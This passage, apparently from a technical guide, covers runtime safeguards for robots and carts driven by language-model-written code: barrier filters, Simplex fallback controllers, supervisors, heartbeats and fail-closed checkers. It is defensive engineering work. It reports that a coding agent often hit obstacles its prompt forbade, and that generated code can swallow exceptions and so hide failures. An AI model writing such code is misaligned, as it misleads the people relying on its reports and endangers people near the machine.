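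The reversed steering sign needs a different barrier function, because the wall is beside the cart. *h* can be 0.27 m minus the measured distance from the centre line. With *α* = 1, the filter limits the sideways speed away from the centre, in m/s, to the value of *h* in metres. The faulty program commands a speed equal to half the distance from the centre, so the filter first intervenes at 0.18 m, about 4.4 seconds after the cart starts 2 cm off centre. From then on the filter slows the drift, and the cart never passes 0.27 m.

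The filter prevents the collision but does not correct the program. The cart travels down the corridor close to the edge of its permitted area, while the program keeps commanding the wrong direction and raises no error. The filter should therefore record each intervention, because a long series of corrections in the same direction is strong evidence of a fault.

### What filtering costs: AEGIS

AEGIS is a barrier filter for a robot arm. It corrects the motion commands from a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The model doesn't write code, but a program would send the filter the same kind of command.

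AEGIS, the system in *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), uses a separate vision-language model to name the most important obstacle. Other software locates the obstacle with depth cameras and fits an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around it. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and *h* is the distance between the two. At each step, AEGIS takes 0.356 ms to find the command closest to the original one that satisfies the barrier condition.

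The researchers also built SafeLIBERO, a benchmark with 32 simulated scenes in which an obstacle stands near the target or in the arm's way. The table compares the original model with and without AEGIS when the arm could both move and rotate its gripper:

| Tasks | No collision, without AEGIS | No collision, with AEGIS | Task success, without AEGIS | Task success, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
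| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long, with two parts | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Filtering can improve task success because, without it, the arm often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid or blocked the object it had to pick up. But on the long tasks, success fell by 8 percentage points with filtering.

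Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training data, such as unusual heights, where the model may behave erratically. Xu, Shang and colleagues, who developed a competing method, argue in *SAFEHARNESS* (2026) that a filter can veto a bad movement but cannot plan a better route, and that this drawback is greater when a task has two parts. Both explanations are plausible, but neither accounts for why AEGIS raised success on the long tasks from 35.8% to 43.8% when the arm could move but not rotate its gripper.

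Collisions occurred in 31.1% of episodes with AEGIS, despite a proof that the gripper will not hit the obstacle. The proof assumes that the system has found the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose it and the gripper. The software sometimes chose the wrong object, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. The rest of the arm could also hit something, because the filter protected only the gripper.

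Later methods have done better on SafeLIBERO. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds the barrier conditions into the process that generates the movements, and reports 82.81% collision avoidance and 81.62% task success. SafeHarness works with coding agents, so its results are closer to what can be expected of control code written by language models. With GPT-6 Astra and no added safeguard, the agent avoided collisions in only 34.4% of episodes, although its prompt forbade touching the obstacle and its written reasoning mentioned it.

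SafeHarness makes the agent propose a route before the arm moves. Separate software rejects the route if the gripper would pass within 12 cm of an obstacle or less than 5 cm above it, and the agent then proposes another. The software repeats the check before each movement. The system also chooses how to grip or release an object when an obstacle is close. Collision avoidance rose to 91.9%, and task success rose from 50.0% to 81.2%. Success on long tasks was 77.5%.

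The comparison with the unprotected agent is good evidence for SafeHarness, because both used the same model and tools. The comparison with AEGIS is weaker evidence, because the systems differ in much more than their safeguards. A filter that can only slow the cart will leave it waiting behind a parked trolley. A person or program has to plan a route around it, and the filter should check that route too.

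Checks that need a language model, such as spotting a wet floor, are too slow to correct each movement. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes running them about once a second alongside a fast geometric filter.

### False alarms, late detection and bad sensor data

False alarms, or interventions when there is no real danger, can make a machine less safe if people respond by switching off the safeguard. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. The developers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions".

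The Auto GCAS team also measured when an intervention would feel premature. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The team then decided that the system should intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a recovery. An engineer could run a similar trial with the cart and the people who work in the corridor, starting with a foam obstacle instead of a person.

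Reducing false alarms usually delays the response to real dangers. Suppose dust causes occasional false readings, so the engineer requires three readings in a row before the cart brakes. The two extra readings add 0.10 s of delay, so the term 0.25*v* in the barrier function becomes 0.35*v*. At a distance of 1.25 m, the highest permitted speed drops from 1.30 to 1.17 m/s. If the engineer forgets to change the formula, a cart travelling at 1.30 m/s may stop 0.13 m too close to the obstacle.

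Allowing for sensor error also reduces the permitted speed. With the front scanner's 0.05 m margin, a reading of 1.25 m permits only about 1.25 m/s. The margin does not help if the scanner keeps repeating an old reading.

Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that each component still sends a regular signal, called a heartbeat, and that its data are within a reasonable range. The cart's monitor can also compare sensors. If the wheels are turning but the distance to a fixed wall has not changed for several checks, the scanner may have frozen or the wheels may be slipping. The monitor cannot always distinguish these faults, but it can stop the cart in either case.

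The right response to bad data depends on the machine. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a system it relies on has failed, because a manoeuvre based on wrong orientation data could fly the aircraft into the ground. The cart can stop in the corridor, so its filter should brake when distance readings are missing or contradictory.

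## Switching to a fallback controller

A safety filter corrects a program's commands but leaves the program in control. If the program keeps steering the cart towards the wall, it is safer to switch to a simpler controller. Engineers have had a design for this, the Simplex architecture, since the 1990s.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) calls the three parts of this design the advanced controller, the baseline controller and the decision module. On the cart, the advanced controller is the program that the language model wrote. The baseline controller is the fallback controller, and it only brakes. Every 0.05 s, the decision module chooses which of the two may command the motors.

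The engineer has to verify the fallback and the decision module, but not the program. As with a safety filter, this verification remains valid when the model writes a new program. Chen and colleagues' quadcopter had a similar arrangement, with a complex flight controller inside the container and a simple one outside. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, proposes a Simplex layer for robots and vehicles that use language models and other large neural networks.

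### Why switching keeps the cart safe

The decision module can't simply check whether the cart's next position is safe, because by then it may be too late to brake. The safety argument instead relies on four statements:

- From its present position and speed, the cart can still stop in time if the fallback takes over.
- The same will be true after one more cycle of the program, whatever the program commands.
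- The fallback brakes as well as the engineer assumed.
- The decision module measures the situation correctly, finishes on time, and hands over as soon as one more cycle of the program could be too much.

The program keeps control only while another cycle is harmless, so the cart can still stop in time when that cycle ends. The same reasoning applies to the next cycle. When another cycle might not be harmless, the fallback takes over while the cart still has enough room to stop.

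The table shows what happens at 2.0 m/s if one of the statements is false. In every row except the first, a stationary person is 2.0 m ahead when braking becomes necessary. Stopping would normally leave a gap of 0.5 m.

| False statement | Example | Speed on reaching the person |
|---|---|---|
| The cart can still stop in time | The person steps out of a doorway 1.2 m ahead | 1.1 m/s |
| One more cycle of the program is harmless | The cart is travelling at 3.0 m/s because nothing enforces the 2.0 m/s limit | 2.0 m/s |
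| The fallback brakes as expected | A wet floor halves the deceleration | 1.0 m/s |
| The decision module works | It freezes for an extra 0.5 s | 1.4 m/s |

A decision module can also detect the danger and still choose the wrong command. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which adds safeguards to neural networks that drive simulated cars, includes an example with animals crossing the road. One of the safeguards compared requested braking, but the system chose between plans by their overall score, and the original plan scored higher. The car braked later but still collided. A fallback should therefore take priority once the switching condition is met, rather than compete on a score that also rewards progress.

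### The cart's switching condition

The switching condition depends on the highest speed the program could reach, not the speed it normally requests. If *v*max is that speed in metres per second, the rule for a stationary person is:

```text
hand over when   distance <= 0.5 + 0.25 vmax + vmax²/4
```

This is the earlier formula for a stationary person, with *v*max in place of the current speed. If the gate below the program enforces a limit of 2.0 m/s, the cart switches at 2.0 m, as before. If the program could drive the cart at up to 3.0 m/s, the cart must switch at 0.5 + 0.75 + 2.25 = 3.5 m.

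The longer distance applies even if the program has never gone faster than 1.5 m/s, because the argument must hold for anything the program might do. A speed limit in the prompt or in the program's own code does not reduce the distance. For a person walking towards the cart at 1.6 m/s, the higher speed raises the distance from 4.0 m to 6.3 m.

The cart can switch later if the decision module also uses the measured speed. Suppose the cart is travelling at 1.0 m/s and can accelerate at no more than 1.0 m/s². Before the brakes act, it can reach at most 1.25 m/s and travel 0.28 m. It then travels up to 0.39 m while braking, so it can wait to switch until a stationary person is about 1.2 m away. However, the argument now also depends on the speed sensor and the acceleration limit.

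Phan and colleagues applied the same worst-case reasoning to the battery of a simulated rover that had no map. The rover had to keep enough energy to return to the last charging station it had passed. Before each planning period, the decision module added up four amounts of energy:

- what the rover would use in one more period with both wheels at full speed
- what it would need to undo that movement
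- what it would need to turn around
- what it would need to retrace its route to the station.

The rover turned back when the battery held no more than the total. In one run, it turned back with 29.07 of 100 units left and reached the station with 0.07. The condition wasted very little energy, but the simulation assumed no errors in the rover's movement or position. If the return trip had used 0.3% more energy, the rover would have run out before reaching the station, so a real rover would need a larger margin.

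### Verifying the fallback in advance or checking it every cycle

Traditionally, engineers verify the fallback before the machine runs. For the cart, they measure the brakes and calculate the stopping distance, and each check is then a single comparison. For a more complicated machine, they may find no formula for the check, or only one that forbids many safe states.

Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which software simulates a fixed fallback manoeuvre from the current state. The program may continue only if the simulated manoeuvre stays within all limits and ends in a state where the machine can safely remain, such as a cart at rest or an aeroplane circling. This approach adapts more easily to changing surroundings, but long manoeuvres are harder to predict accurately.

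Black-Box Simplex goes further and allows the fallback itself to be wrong. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, describe the following cycle:

1. The main controller proposes its next command.
2. The fallback adds a series of commands that should bring the machine to safety afterwards. For the cart, the complete plan might be "1.5 m/s for 0.05 s, then brake to a stop".
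3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe to the end, and the machine could stay safe by repeating the last command forever, the decision module stores the plan and sends its first command to the motors.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the decision module continues with the last plan it stored.

The machine always has a safe plan because it starts with one and the decision module replaces it only with another safe plan. This proof requires the decision module to be correct and its model of the machine to be accurate, but neither controller has to be correct.

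A decision module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but it would be useless, so the researchers separately prove that the main controller can stay in control all the time. This requires that the machine can recover from each of the main controller's commands, that the fallback finds a safe plan whenever there is one, and that the decision module accepts every safe plan.

In one simulation, 12 robots started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side. Ten times, the decision module rejected a new plan and used a stored one instead. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, where the minimum allowed distance was 1.7. In a test with seven robots, checking a plan while allowing for sensor errors or disturbances took about 2 ms on a laptop, which would fit easily into the cart's 50 ms cycle.

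The researchers also simulated groups of F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The fallback controller used neural networks developed to keep two aircraft apart, so it was unreliable with more than two. In the simulations with Black-Box Simplex, the aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

| Number of aircraft | Closest distance with the neural networks alone | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
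|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the neural networks were safe on their own but forced long detours. Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft closer to their direct routes because it intervened only when necessary.

These results are good evidence that the method can work with a faulty fallback, but weaker evidence that it could control real aircraft. A margin of half a foot leaves almost no room for prediction error. The software simulated each aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so in the 2 seconds between decisions, one processor core could simulate only about 7 seconds of flight for all 15 aircraft, while flying straight across the circle took nearly two minutes. Real-time use would probably require many cores or much faster software.

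For the cart, braking that the engineer has verified in advance is better because it is simple and needs almost no computing. Black-Box Simplex is more useful for a machine that cannot just stop, or whose safe manoeuvre depends on what is around it.

### When disturbances are random

Simplex proofs usually assume that disturbances stay within known limits. Some random disturbances have no upper limit, so a controller facing them can make harm unlikely but not impossible.

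*Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo, 2019) introduces Safe-visor, which allows a set probability of failure over a fixed period. Before the machine operates, software divides its possible states into a grid. For each state, it computes the safest command and the risk that remains if the machine follows the safest commands from then on.

During operation, a supervisor takes the probability that the machine would have stayed safe under the commands it has carried out so far. It multiplies this by the probability that the machine will stay safe if it carries out the new command and then follows the safest commands. If the tolerated failure probability is 1%, the product must be at least 99%. For example, when the first probability is 99.7%, a new command is acceptable if the second is 99.5%, which gives a product of 99.2%, but not if it is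 99.2%, which gives 98.9%. The main controller can therefore take some risks until it has used up the tolerated 1%.

The researchers tested this on a simulated room that had to stay between 19 and 21 °C for six hours. The main controller always left the heater off. Without the supervisor, the room became too cold in every run. With it, the temperature stayed within the limits in 99.02% of a million runs, above the required 99%, even though the supervisor accepted about 19% of the controller's commands.

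The room has only one measured quantity, which the researchers divided into 2,000 values. Three quantities at the same resolution would give 8 billion states. The engineer must also know how likely disturbances of each size are. A risk tolerance that suits a heater may be far too high for a vehicle. If the cart makes 100 trips a day, a 1% risk per trip allows an average of one accident a day.

### Stopping, retreating, replanning or calling a person

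A fallback that brakes can leave the cart waiting indefinitely, so the engineer also has to decide what happens next. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, propose a ladder of four responses for a robot with no permitted action left:

1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that the engineer verified in advance.
2. Back up a short way to the last state in which the robot had a permitted action.
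3. Search again for a plan, with more varied candidates and a shorter planning period.
4. Ask a person to operate the robot remotely, and save the recorded data for analysis.

Under the paper's assumptions, the robot can always stop, so the later steps make most sense as ways to get it moving again. The paper assumes that the sensors have no blind spots and that the robot's model includes every load. A cart carrying an unexpectedly heavy parcel may therefore fail to stop.

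Retreating along a path the robot has already travelled is safe only if nothing has since moved into it. Phan and colleagues' rover could retrace its route because the simulated obstacles stayed still. The cart has scanners at the front and sides but none at the back, so it could reverse into someone walking behind it. It should skip the retreat unless the engineer adds a rear scanner.

Retracing a path is difficult even without moving obstacles. If the rover replays its wheel commands in reverse, small errors accumulate. If it drives straight from one recorded point to the next, it cuts corners and may hit something. Phan and colleagues instead recalculated the speeds at each step to keep the rover close to its original path.

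They also had to make two parts of the rover switch together. When the part that chooses destinations selected the charging station, the part that steers had to start retracing the route, or the rover might have taken a detour that needed more energy than the battery held. Likewise, if the cart's route planner cancels a delivery, the steering program must not continue towards the dock.

Replanning suits the cart because a language model can take a minute to write a new program while the cart stands still. The new program has to pass the same checks as the old one. If it fails, or the corridor stays blocked, the cart should call a person.

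Zhong, Liu and Wang also recommend reporting how often a robot uses each response, along with its collision rate. A robot that stops every few metres may never hit anything but will deliver few parcels.

### AutoAgent0: recovery manoeuvres in traffic

Cars need a way to continue more than the cart does, because waiting for a person at every blockage would hold up traffic. In AutoAgent0, a neural network does the normal driving and proposes paths. Separate software detects objects, and fixed rules score each path for collision risk, lane keeping, progress and other criteria.

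If no path passes, a vision-language model (Claude Opus 5 in the main tests) chooses from a library of 15 manoeuvres, such as braking, creeping forward, reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. Conventional software generates several versions of the chosen manoeuvre and checks them against the same rules. If they all fail, the model receives the reasons and can choose again, with at most three calls per recovery. If nothing passes, the car brakes.

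This last-resort braking does not have to pass the rules, so it lacks the safety assurance that the checked manoeuvres have. In Simplex, the program may continue only while the fallback can still bring the machine to safety. AutoAgent0 does not guarantee this, so a car with no acceptable manoeuvres left may already be too close to an obstacle to stop in time.

The researchers added the safeguards one at a time and tested each version on Fail2Drive, a simulated benchmark that includes unusual situations:

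| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the rules, and braking if no path passes | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better object detection as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The recovery manoeuvres helped more cars finish the route but nearly tripled collisions compared with braking alone. *AutoAgent0* attributes the extra collisions to the risk of moving past a blockage. If safety matters more than finishing the route, braking alone is the better choice in these tests.

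The simulator also paused while the model chose a manoeuvre, which took a median of 4.18 seconds per request. At 50 km/h, a real car would travel about 58 m in that time. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not show that the system would protect a car during such a delay, and that a real car would need an independent safety controller running all the time.

### Giving control back

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the machine is back in the safe set, and latched systems, which wait for a separate release condition. Black-Box Simplex is unlatched and returns control as soon as a new plan passes.

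Returning control to the program immediately can cause rapid switching. Suppose a person walks ahead of the cart at 1.0 m/s and the program requests 1.5 m/s. The fallback brakes when the gap falls to 2.0 m. As soon as the gap grows slightly, the program takes over and speeds up, and the gap shrinks again. Each switch may be safe, but the repeated braking shakes the parcels and wears out the brakes.

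Separate thresholds for switching to the fallback and back prevent rapid alternation between controllers. For example, a cart's fallback could take over when an obstacle is 2.0 m away and return control only after the gap has been at least 3.0 m for one second. At a closing speed of 0.5 m/s, the gap then takes at least two seconds to shrink to 2.0 m again. The thresholds should not be too far apart, because a stopped cart would keep waiting while someone stood between them, for example 2.5 m away.

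The release condition should also depend on why the fallback took over. A person in the corridor is normal, so the cart can continue once the way is clear. A drift towards the wall suggests a fault in the program, so the cart should stay still until someone has investigated. It should do the same after several handovers within a minute.

The program may also have the wrong position for the cart. Suppose the program drives the cart at 1.5 m/s for 8 seconds and then turns it into a side corridor. If the fallback holds the cart still for 3 of those seconds while the program's clock keeps running, the cart will turn 4.5 m too early. It is safest to restart the program at a point the engineer has approved, with fresh sensor readings.

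Even a successful return of control is a poor guide to how the rest of the trip will go, because the car may get past one obstacle and then collide with something else or get stuck again. The share of AutoAgent0's recoveries that led to a sustained return to normal driving was 67.4% with Claude Opus 5 and 71.0% with GPT-6 Astra, but the share of successful routes was 83.4% with both models.

### A fallback that relies on the same perception

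The fallback cannot help if the decision module fails to detect that it is needed. If the module shares the program's scanner, it will miss the same people the program misses, as a monitor would, and leave the program in control. Zheng and colleagues warn that perception errors carry over into the list of objects and positions that later checks rely on. They recommend that perception software explicitly report its uncertainty. The cart's decision module can then treat an uncertain area as occupied.

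The fallback may also need perception for its own manoeuvre. Braking needs very little, but moving aside requires finding free space. If `offset_from_centre()` reports left as right and the fallback uses it to steer to the middle of the corridor while stopping, the cart will steer towards the wall, just as it did under the program. The cart's fallback should therefore brake without using that function.

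In the AutoAgent0 tests, better object detection roughly halved collisions in the version without recovery manoeuvres. When the researchers gave the full system exact object data from the simulator, the share of successful routes rose from 83.4% to 90.3%, but collisions fell by only about a quarter, from 0.145 to 0.110 per route. A separate sensor for the decision module is therefore worth having, but the fallback's manoeuvres need testing even when object data is exact.

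## Handling crashes, hangs and missing commands

A control program can also crash, get stuck in an endless loop or stop sending commands. A safe mode triggered by these failures is easy to build, because the engineer does not need to predict why the program will fail.

### Why a crash may not stop the cart

When the cart's program requests 1.5 m/s, it sets a target for the motor controller. The controller runs its own loop, which compares the wheel speed with the target and adjusts the current, supplying more if the corridor slopes upwards. This keeps the cart moving smoothly between commands, but if the program crashes, the controller may keep driving the motors at the last target speed until something replaces the target or cuts the power.

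The code that stops the cart has to be outside the program. A handler inside the program could send a stop before the program exits, but it will not run if the operating system kills the program for using too much memory, or if the program hangs before reaching it.

### Catching failures from outside

On the cart, a small supervisor starts the program and watches it. The engineer writes the supervisor, which runs in its own process:

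```python
program = start_in_sandbox("trip.py")
started = clock()
while program.running():
    if clock() - started > 120 or gate.silence() > 1.0:
        gate.stop()              # lasts until a person clears it
        program.kill()
        break
    wait(0.05)
if program.exit_code() != 0 or not parked_in_dock():
    gate.stop()
    save_report(program)
```

An unhandled exception produces a nonzero exit code, so the supervisor can detect a crash without a list of possible errors. The supervisor also checks that the cart is in the dock, because a program can end without an error while the cart is still halfway down the corridor.

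The 120-second limit is only a backstop, because at 1.5 m/s the cart could travel 180 m in that time. The supervisor therefore also measures how long the gate has gone without a valid command. The program sends no speeds while `dock()` runs, so this count pauses and `dock()` needs its own time limit. Timeouts should use a clock that only counts forwards, because if the computer corrects its time of day during a trip, a timeout based on that time could fire too early or too late.

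The supervisor sends the stop command before it kills the program, so the cart starts braking even if killing the program takes a while. Killing the program is safer than raising a timeout exception inside it, because the program may catch the exception and keep running.

A handler outside the generated code can still catch failures it wasn't meant for. In *LACUNA* (2026), a running program can ask a language model for a missing piece of code. If the compiler rejects the code, the model receives the errors and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. If they all fail, the surrounding program gets an exception and can run a fallback. But the generated code may itself request more code, and the outer handler also catches those compile failures, even unrelated ones. On the cart, a handler meant for missing steering code might run because the code for a spoken announcement did not compile.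 *LACUNA* also has a call that returns the failure as an ordinary value, so the requesting code can handle it directly.

### Heartbeats and expiring commands

The cart's speed commands can serve as its heartbeat, since a working program sends one every 0.05 s. Under the permission scope, each command expires after 0.15 s, and the gate then brakes. The program can miss two commands in a row without any effect. If it pauses for 0.2 s, the gate sends a brake command for about 0.05 s and the cart loses roughly 0.1 m/s. If no command arrives for a second, the supervisor stops the cart until someone clears it.

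A heartbeat should come from the same loop that calculates the commands. If a separate thread sends it, it can continue after the steering loop has hung. Only valid commands should count as heartbeats, so that a program sending NaN every 0.05 s does not keep the cart moving. The gate answers the program's calls to `offset_from_centre()`, so it can also require a fresh sensor reading by rejecting speed commands sent more than 0.10 s after the last call.

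The gate and the supervisor can crash too, so the motor controller needs its own timeout for commands from the gate. As a further backup, many machines have a hardware watchdog, a timer that cuts the power or restarts the computer unless software resets it regularly.

Any delay before braking adds to the stopping distance. The distances in the table are for a cart travelling at 2.0 m/s, and each includes 0.4 m for the response time and 1.0 m for braking.

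| What starts the braking | Delay | Distance until the cart stands still |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor that detects the problem at its next check | 0.05 s | 1.5 m |
| The gate, when a command expires | 0.15 s | 1.7 m |
| A motor controller with a 0.5 s timeout | 0.5 s | 2.4 m |
| The expiry of a 5 s command, the shortest that DrivingBench allowed | 5 s | 11.4 m |

Suppose a person is standing 2.0 m ahead when the commands stop, and only the 0.5 s timeout is working. The cart travels 1.4 m before it begins to slow down, then hits the person at about 1.3 m/s.

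### Current timeouts in ROS 2 and PX4

In ROS 2, ros2_control's *diff_drive_controller* steers robots by turning their left and right wheels at different speeds. When a command is too old, the controller replaces it with zero speed, according to the ROS change log. The default limit is half a second, both in the documentation for the development version and in Humble, a release from 2022. In Humble, the controller can calculate a command's age from the time stamp in the message, so a command delayed half a second by a congested network is already out of date when it arrives.

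The cart would need a different controller, because this one ignores sideways speeds. But the default timeout shows why an engineer should calculate the stopping distance before accepting a timeout. The cart's gate sends a command every 0.05 s, so the cart's motor controller could use a timeout of 0.10 s, which would reduce the stopping distance from 2.4 m to 1.6 m.

The ROS 2 controller also has no deceleration limit by default. After a timeout, it can request zero speed in a single step, which might topple a tall load. A gentle limit avoids this but lengthens the stop. If the controller slowed the cart at 0.5 m/s² after a 0.5 s timeout, braking would take 4.0 m and the whole stop 5.4 m.

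PX4 is open-source flight software for drones and other vehicles. In its offboard mode, an outside program tells the vehicle where to go or how fast to move. PX4 requires a signal at least twice a second as proof that the program is still running (*Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)*). If the signal stops for longer than a configurable timeout, PX4 leaves offboard mode and lands or takes another chosen action.

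The signal that shows a program is still running depends on how the program communicates. Over MAVLink, a common message format for drones, the commands themselves serve as the signal. Over ROS 2, the signal is a separate message, and according to PX4's documentation, the failsafe will not trigger if the signal continues but the commands stop. A drone could then keep flying at the last requested velocity while its program is stuck.

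The forum post *Offboard Control with PX4 & ROS 2 (Micro XRCE-DDS)* describes a mistake that could lead a programmer into this trap. Beginners often send the first messages from a loop that sleeps between them, which blocks the thread and keeps the ROS 2 program from processing anything else. Moving the signal to its own thread would fix the blocking, but the signal would then continue even if the steering code hung.

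Two other PX4 choices are worth copying. PX4 ignores a MAVLink message with an invalid orientation and does not count it as evidence that the outside program is still working. Version 1.16 also requires more than a second of steady signal before it hands control to the outside program. The cart could require the same before it restarts, so that a program that keeps crashing and recovering would not move it in short bursts.

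### Choosing how to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. They differ in when the machine loses power:

| Category | What happens | Use on the cart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the actuators goes off immediately | The emergency button, which also lets springs close the brakes |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, and the power goes off once it has stopped | A stop that a person has to clear, such as after a crash |
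| 2 | The machine brakes under control, and the power stays on | Braking while the gate waits for the next valid command |

The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, so the machine cannot remain powered afterwards. Category 1 usually gives a smoother stop, but it needs a working motor controller. Category 0 works without one, but the cart can no longer steer, and its spring brakes may not stop it in the same distance. The engineer should measure the stopping distance for both categories with the heaviest load.

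A system can respond differently to short and long failures, as the cart does with its two limits on silence. PX4 also responds in stages. According to its *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, most failsafes first hold the vehicle for a set time, so that the user can notice the problem and override the response, and then carry out the selected action. In version 1.16, the options after losing the offboard signal include returning, landing and switching to a mode in which a pilot flies the drone. Switching to that mode only helps if a pilot is ready, and landing can be dangerous above a road or water.

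### When the checker fails

The code that checks commands can crash as well. A checker fails open if commands pass when it breaks, and fails closed if they do not. On the cart, a few lines decide which it is:

```python
allowed = False
try:
    allowed = check(command)
except Exception:
    record_fault()
if not allowed:
    brake()
```

If the first line set `allowed` to `True`, any error in `check` would let the command through.

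*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a fail-closed design for robots that follow a language model's plans. One gate checks whether the user authorised an action, and another checks whether it is safe. The controller acts only if both gates accept the action, so if either gate crashes, the robot does not continue its mission.

This policy makes the robot easier to halt, because an attacker can stop every delivery by overloading the gate. The paper's proofs do not cover such attacks or power failures. For most carts, it is reasonable to accept late parcels to avoid driving without checks.

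The same rule must not apply to emergency actions, because a broken checker would then block the brake. Chepuri and Srivastava treat emergency behaviour separately from mission actions. On the cart, braking, stopping, sounding an alarm and calling a person should remain available when the checker fails. These actions should take no values from the control code, and the brake command should reach the motors without passing through the checker.

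### Exceptions that the program hides

The supervisor notices an exception only if it ends the program or interrupts its commands. A language model may write code that prevents both:

```python
offset = 0
while distance_to("dock") > 2.0:
    try:
        offset = offset_from_centre()
    except Exception:
        pass                     # carry on with the previous value
    cart.set_velocity(forward=1.5, left=-0.5 * offset)
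    wait(0.05)
cart.dock()
```

If the sensor fails when the cart is 0.10 m left of centre, the program keeps requesting 0.05 m/s to the right. The cart crosses the centre line and reaches the 0.27 m limit on the right after about 7.4 seconds. Throughout, the heartbeat stays regular and the program calls for a fresh reading every cycle, but none arrives.

*AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-generated code, describes such hidden exceptions as a pattern engineers notice when working with AI coding tools. It suggests that a crash is the worst visible outcome, while a swallowed error makes the program appear to keep working.

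*Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models from 2024 on 230 Java tasks. Only 1 to 3% of the functions that compiled contained an exception handler, about the same as in code written by people. But on average 43.1% of the functions had weaker checks than the human versions, mostly because they lacked a condition, such as a test for an empty input. A missing check often leads to a crash, which the supervisor can catch. The study mainly counted conditions in the code, which is a rough measure of robustness, and its results are weak evidence about larger models or robot programs.

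The engineer can protect the cart from hidden exceptions without knowing how common they are. Before the trip, a tool can find every exception handler in the program's code and reject any that does not pass the error on. The gate should also report a failed sensor call to the supervisor before returning the error to the program, so that the cart can brake regardless of what the program does with the exception.

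### When a zero command is dangerous

The effect of a zero command depends on the machine and on what the command controls. A drone with rotors hovers at zero speed, which uses up the battery and requires a good estimate of its motion, but it falls at zero thrust. In PX4's mode for controlling motors directly, NaN maps to the disarmed setting, so a calculation that produces NaN by mistake could switch off a motor in flight.

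A robot arm carrying a heavy part can hold it at zero speed while its motors have power. With zero torque and no brakes, the part falls. If the arm has trapped someone's hand, holding still keeps the hand trapped, so the arm may need to move back slowly or let a person push it away.

A car that stops in a fast lane may cause a collision. SAE J3016, the standard that defines terms for automated driving, therefore uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot continue. The car may have to keep driving to reach that state, for example to get to the hard shoulder. It then needs working steering and perception even though something has already gone wrong.

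Three incidents show how a response to a problem can make matters worse. None of them involved code written by a language model.

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, failed in June 1996. According to the inquiry board's report, software in the unit that measured the rocket's motion tried to convert a number to a 16-bit integer, but the number was too large. This raised an exception about 37 seconds after the main engine ignited. The software was specified to respond by reporting the failure and shutting down the unit's processor. A backup unit running identical software had already shut down for the same reason. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to one side. The rocket turned sharply, began to break up and destroyed itself.

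The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off, so the rocket could have kept flying without it. The board criticised an approach that treated exceptions as random hardware faults, for which switching to a backup makes sense. It recommended that sensors keep sending their best available data. A second copy of the same program would be just as poor a backup on the cart.

A program can also mistake an error code for a measurement. If `distance_to("dock")` returned −1 after a failure, the test `distance_to("dock") > 2.0` would be false and the program would call `dock()` with the cart still in the middle of the corridor. The gate would block this call because it measures the distance itself, but the function should raise an error instead of returning −1.

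In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The driverless car also hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles reported that the driverless car travelled about 20 feet (6 m) and reached 7 mph. According to Cruise's recall report to the US road safety regulator, the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, so it commanded the car to leave the traffic lane when the car should have stayed where it was.

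Pulling over is often a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here it depended on a wrong judgement about what had just happened. After any contact with an unknown object, the cart should stay still until a person has looked underneath and around it, rather than retreat or replan as it would in a blocked corridor.

The incident with Waymo's driverless cars began with a power cut, not a software crash. In December 2025, the power cut switched off many traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the surge in requests caused a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

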